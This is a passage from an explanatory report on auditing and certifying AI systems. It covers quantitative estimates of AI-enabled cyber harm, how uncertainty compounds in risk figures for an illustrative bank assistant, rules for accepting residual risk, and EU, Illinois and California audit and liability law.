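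SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to estimate the harm from AI-assisted hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success for each. Nine security experts estimated how these factors would change for one kind of ransomware attack if the attackers had AI that could solve particular hacking exercises. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. To cover all nine kinds of attack, the researchers had a language model make estimates in the role of five different experts. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the estimated ranges many times, to get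 a range for the total harm.

For the ransomware attack, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When each set of estimates was multiplied together to calculate how much AI increases the risk, the human and model results could differ more than tenfold. The range of possible harm also widened when the AI was assumed to be more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

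In two of the nine models, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The researchers think this was partly because the language model predicted that clumsy AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly because its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original data. A model of assessment's effect could show a false benefit in the same way. SaferAI's models estimate how much harm AI adds, so to measure the reduction from assessment, the experts would also have to estimate each factor with and without an assessment.

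Some dangers can't be given a number because there isn't enough evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to compare AI companies' safety limits. It cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If assessment prevented 1% of that, it would save $1 billion to $10 billion a year. For biological weapons, the paper found too little evidence to calculate a limit and listed the missing evidence instead.

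### How uncertainty accumulates

The illustrative 15% for repairs came from five single values. With a range for each one, the answer becomes much less definite:

| Factor | Low | Value used so far | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Detection rate | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share acted on | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Effectiveness of the fix | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Share that lasts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
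| Risk removed | 3% | 15% | 48% |

Although none of these ranges is especially wide, the highest result is about fifteen times the lowest. The five factors are unlikely to all be at their worst or all at their best. If every value within a range is equally likely and the factors vary independently, nine results in ten fall between about 7% and 26%, or roughly $37,000 to $128,000 a year for the bank. But a developer that hides systems from assessors may also ignore their findings, and links like this make extreme results more likely. SaferAI accounts for a related problem in its simulations by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together.

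Researchers could also ask experts about the total effect directly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. Audits were among the most popular measures, along with incident reporting and risk assessments before release. The survey measured how many experts expected a benefit, not how large a benefit they expected. It also asked them to assume that the law required the audits and that competent people carried them out, which is more than most AI companies face today. Only about 8% of the respondents worked in industry. A repeat survey could ask for a percentage reduction and a range, and researchers could later compare the answers for common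 harms with what happened.

### Figures that audit programmes could publish

An audit programme could publish five figures each year, and the counts used to calculate them, without waiting for a perfect study. The entries for the bank are illustrative.

| Figure | What it measures | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of estimated losses that comes from features the assessor examined | 70% |
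| Planted-flaw detection rate | Planted flaws found, alongside false alarms on clean copies | 30 of 50 found; 2 of 20 clean copies flagged |
| Findings closed | Serious findings that led to a repair, as a share of all those reported | 10 of 20 |
| Retest results | Success rate of a fresh team's attacks on the old and repaired versions | 3.0% before, 0.6% after |
| Incidents per unit of use | Account takeovers and mistaken payments per million conversations | 80 and 500 before, 68 and 425 after |

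Coverage is the least certain of these figures, because someone has to estimate the losses from features that nobody examined. The share of findings closed is much easier to establish, and publishing it would show how many repairs the Belfer researchers could not see. If the findings carry roughly equal risk, the reduction is the product of the first four figures, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 17%. A second retest six months later would show how much of each repair had lasted. If a tenth of the benefit had been lost, the estimate would fall to about 15%.

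Incident rates provide a check on that estimate. If takeovers at one bank with a million conversations a year fell from 80 to 68, the bank could not tell whether the drop was due to chance. A programme that pooled the records of ten or twenty banks could distinguish the same proportional drop from chance.

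## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and who bears it?

An assessor can estimate that the bank's assistant will still cause $424,000 of harm a year after repairs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how useful the assistant is, who suffers the losses and whether those people agreed to the risk, none of which can be settled by testing the model.

For frontier models, the developer usually decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this decision depends partly on where people will use the model. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but Anthropic decided that it was low enough to keep offering them.

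It makes sense for one party to estimate the remaining risk and another to decide on release, because an assessor who did both might bias the estimate to justify the decision. But the developer isn't a neutral judge either, because it earns the revenue while other people suffer most of the harm.

### Two rules for accepting risk

One way to decide is to set a limit on risk in advance and refuse any deployment that exceeds it. Another is to require the developer to keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost too much for what they achieve. British safety law has long used this second approach, requiring employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable".

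Suppose the limit for the bank's assistant is $350,000 of expected harm a year, and three further precautions are available (all figures are illustrative).

| Precaution | Cost a year (dollars) | Harm prevented a year (dollars) | Harm remaining if added in this order (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message to confirm unusual payments | 20,000 | 100,000 | 324,000 |
| Staff check of suspicious password resets | 60,000 | 80,000 | 244,000 |
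| Staff check of every payment | 900,000 | 150,000 | 94,000 |

Under the fixed limit, the bank can stop after adding text messages, because $324,000 is below the $350,000 limit. Under the reasonably practicable rule, it also has to check suspicious password resets, because those checks prevent more harm than they cost. Checking every payment costs six times what it saves, so the bank could probably refuse. British courts allow an employer to refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so an employer would still have to take a precaution that cost slightly more than it saved.

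The choice of rule matters most when no practicable precaution makes a system safe enough. In an earlier example, a more capable model had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. If its developer had already taken every reasonable precaution, the reasonably practicable rule would allow the release, while a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 would forbid it. British regulators combine the two approaches. They treat some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances, and expect companies to reduce smaller risks as far as reasonably practicable.

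A fixed limit also needs a precise definition. If the bank adds the text messages and the number of conversations then doubles, expected harm rises to $648,000 a year, well over the limit, although each conversation is as safe as before. The definition must also cover how to treat uncertainty. An assessor whose best estimate is $324,000 may be unable to rule out $600,000, and whether the assistant passes depends on which figure is compared with the limit.

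### European law

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the developers, to manage each system's risks so that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit and initially leaves the judgement to the provider. It also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, which is closer to the reasonably practicable rule than to a fixed limit.

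High-risk systems include tools for hiring, education and credit scoring. A bank's AI assistant that only answers questions and makes payments would probably not qualify, but it would if the bank also used it to judge whether customers were creditworthy.

Even then, no outsider would have to check it before release. Under Article 43, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, assess their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body unless they fully apply recognised European standards or specifications. AI in medical devices and other regulated products goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. If a notified body refuses a certificate that the law requires, the provider can't legally sell the system. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw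 a self-assessed system, but usually only after it is on the market.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending regulation that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

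Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter asks them to test the model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without evaluators if it searched early enough for qualified ones and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

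The Code requires signatories to define acceptable risk and to proceed only if the risk meets their definition. The developer decides what an outside evaluator's findings mean, so a bad result doesn't stop a release by itself. The European Commission can disagree, and since August 2026 it has had the power to fine these developers and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

### Illinois and California

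Illinois is the first American state to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A highly capable model trained with less computing power falls outside the law's definition.

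From 1 January 2028 each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Each company must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act, including by following its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the company may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

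The Illinois Act does not stop a company from deploying a model after a bad audit. The auditor has to describe any serious departure from the rules and recommend improvements, but the Act does not require the company to adopt them. If a company skips the audit or breaks its own framework, for example, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, a first fine is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. The Act does, at least on paper, bar large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in Illinois from 1 January 2027 unless they have filed a statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts.

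California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in judging AI risks. The agency must also set out procedures for suspending them. Companies can develop and sell AI in California without using one.

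CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law, which requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. An audit report must generally state what the auditor did not assess and what evidence or access was missing. Such a rule would have helped with Anthropic's contractor platforms only if the auditor had known they existed. The report must also suggest how to address each deficiency where appropriate, but it goes to the company, and the law does not require publication. The state can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules.

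| Law | What the assessment covers | Who carries it out | From when | Does a bad result stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most stand-alone high-risk systems | The Act's requirements, including acceptable residual risk | The provider | 2 December 2027 | Only if the provider holds back or an authority intervenes |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and many regulated products | The same requirements, along with any product rules | A notified body | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products | Yes, if the notified body refuses a required certificate |
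| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models | The developer and independent evaluators | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Not automatically |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | An auditor the developer hires | 1 January 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 | AI risks, if a company asks for an assessment | A body that the state recognises | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No |
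| California AB 1405 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | A registered auditor | 1 January 2029 | No |

### Why auditors often have no limit to test against

An Illinois auditor will have to check whether a developer follows its own framework, so the audit's value depends heavily on how precise the framework is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept.

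Many of the companies' thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no stated way to measure them. Most companies also use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to break its own rules.

The scores measure what companies have written down against demanding criteria, which come largely from earlier work by one of the study's authors. A company may act more or less carefully than its framework requires, but an outside auditor has to work mainly from the written documents.

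Suppose a framework states that the company will not release a model if the risk of catastrophe is unacceptable, and an auditor estimates the risk at 1 in 5,000. The auditor can't say whether the company has kept its promise, because that estimate would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 but not a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the framework doesn't set one. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still defines acceptable risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders then find it difficult to examine that choice or notice if the company becomes more permissive.

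Few people can estimate the chance of a catastrophe well enough to compare it with such a limit, so Stelling and colleagues recommend translating the tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions. If a model reaches a set level of ability, its safeguards must reach a set level of effectiveness, or the company pauses. For the bank, the rule might be that if the assistant can make payments above $1,000, no more than 1 in 1,000 fraud attempts may succeed. An assessor could support a claim that the assistant meets this rule with 3,000 varied attempts that all fail. The company would still have to justify the figure of 1 in 1,000, but outsiders could at least argue about it.

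A company could improve its framework a great deal by copying its rivals. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework matching the best score on each criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. However, the law gives companies a reason to stay vague, because Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and vague commitments are harder to break than numerical ones.

### Who pays when an approved system fails

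A certificate does not compensate anyone whom the system harms. When a fraudster tricks the bank's assistant, the customer bears the loss until somebody else pays. Banks in many countries must refund payments that a customer did not authorise, so much of the loss would move to the bank, the deployer in this example. The bank may try to recover it from the developer, but software contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay. An insurer may cover either company. The bank's customers will probably pay some of the cost through higher fees.

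People harmed by AI outside banking may have no automatic refund, and often have to sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the general rule that people are liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and the system still hurt somebody, the victim may have no claim for negligence, and a certificate does not give them one. The remaining risk can therefore fall on the victim, unless a contract, an insurance policy or a stricter liability rule covers it.

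Fines under Illinois's SB 315 go into a state fund, not to victims, and victims can't sue for violations of the Act itself. The Act preserves their rights under other laws, so an audited developer gets no immunity.

### Should certified firms get protection from lawsuits?

An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered companies that used the product as well as its developer.

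Supporters wanted to give companies a reason to volunteer. To earn a certificate, a developer would have had to show "heightened care", a higher standard than the ordinary care negligence law requires. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that independent bodies could update their standards as the technology changed, while traditional government agencies would struggle to keep up. They also expected legal clarity to encourage companies to comply and the public to adopt AI. On this view, the public gives up some rights to sue in exchange for safer products.

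Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much safer the products become. Suppose that victims of the bank's assistant normally recover 40% of their losses by suing (ignoring refunds), and that certification reduces the total harm from $500,000 to $424,000. All the recovery rates below are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Total harm a year (dollars) | Share that victims recover | Harm left with victims (dollars) |
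|---|---|---|---|
| No certification | 500,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Certification with a complete defence | 424,000 | 0% | 424,000 |
| Certification with a presumption of care that some victims overcome | 424,000 | 30% | 297,000 |
| Certification with no legal protection | 424,000 | 40% | 254,000 |

With a complete defence, total harm falls by 15%, but the part that victims bear rises by 41%. For victims to be no worse off, certification would have to prevent at least 40% of the harm, a larger reduction than any of the workplace studies found for inspections or certificates. Certification without legal protection is best for victims if companies still volunteer for it. Supporters of the defence could reply that few companies would, which would leave victims with the $300,000.

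The calculation also assumes that companies stay as careful after certification as they were before. The California Senate Judiciary Committee doubted this. Its analysis of the bill described a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. Companies would also have a reason not to look for problems, because ignorance would make it harder to prove they had acted intentionally. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

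The senator behind the bill, Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. Victims could overcome the presumption with contrary evidence, and companies that only used the product lost their protection. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption was also removed before the bill became law.

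Under the final version, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California asked for in 2025. They argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims if the standards were poor. Certification can still help a careful developer, but a jury can also consider what the assessor missed.

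### Would state rules fragment standards?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the final bill. It argued that companies build and sell AI across borders, so California should rely on international standards and existing systems for accrediting auditors. The international committee for AI standards has already published more than 20. If each state recognised different auditors and methods, a company might have to pay for several audits of the same controls, and customers would struggle to compare the results.

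The association also worried that audits would become voluntary in name only. If courts treat an audit as relevant, a company without one may look careless, so companies may buy audits mainly to defend themselves in court. The association wanted the law to state that the absence of an audit could not by itself prove negligence. OpenAI supported both California bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), so it evidently did not share all of these objections.

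So far the states have diverged less than the objection suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI. Illinois will also accept compliance with any future federal law it considers equivalent. California tells its agency to align its criteria with existing standards where feasible, and to avoid making companies repeat substantially similar audits. But Virginia is studying whether to license AI auditors, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports, and each new scheme could make the rules diverge further.

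A single international standard would save companies money and make audits easier to compare, but it would not necessarily set a limit on acceptable risk. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, each company chooses its own limit.
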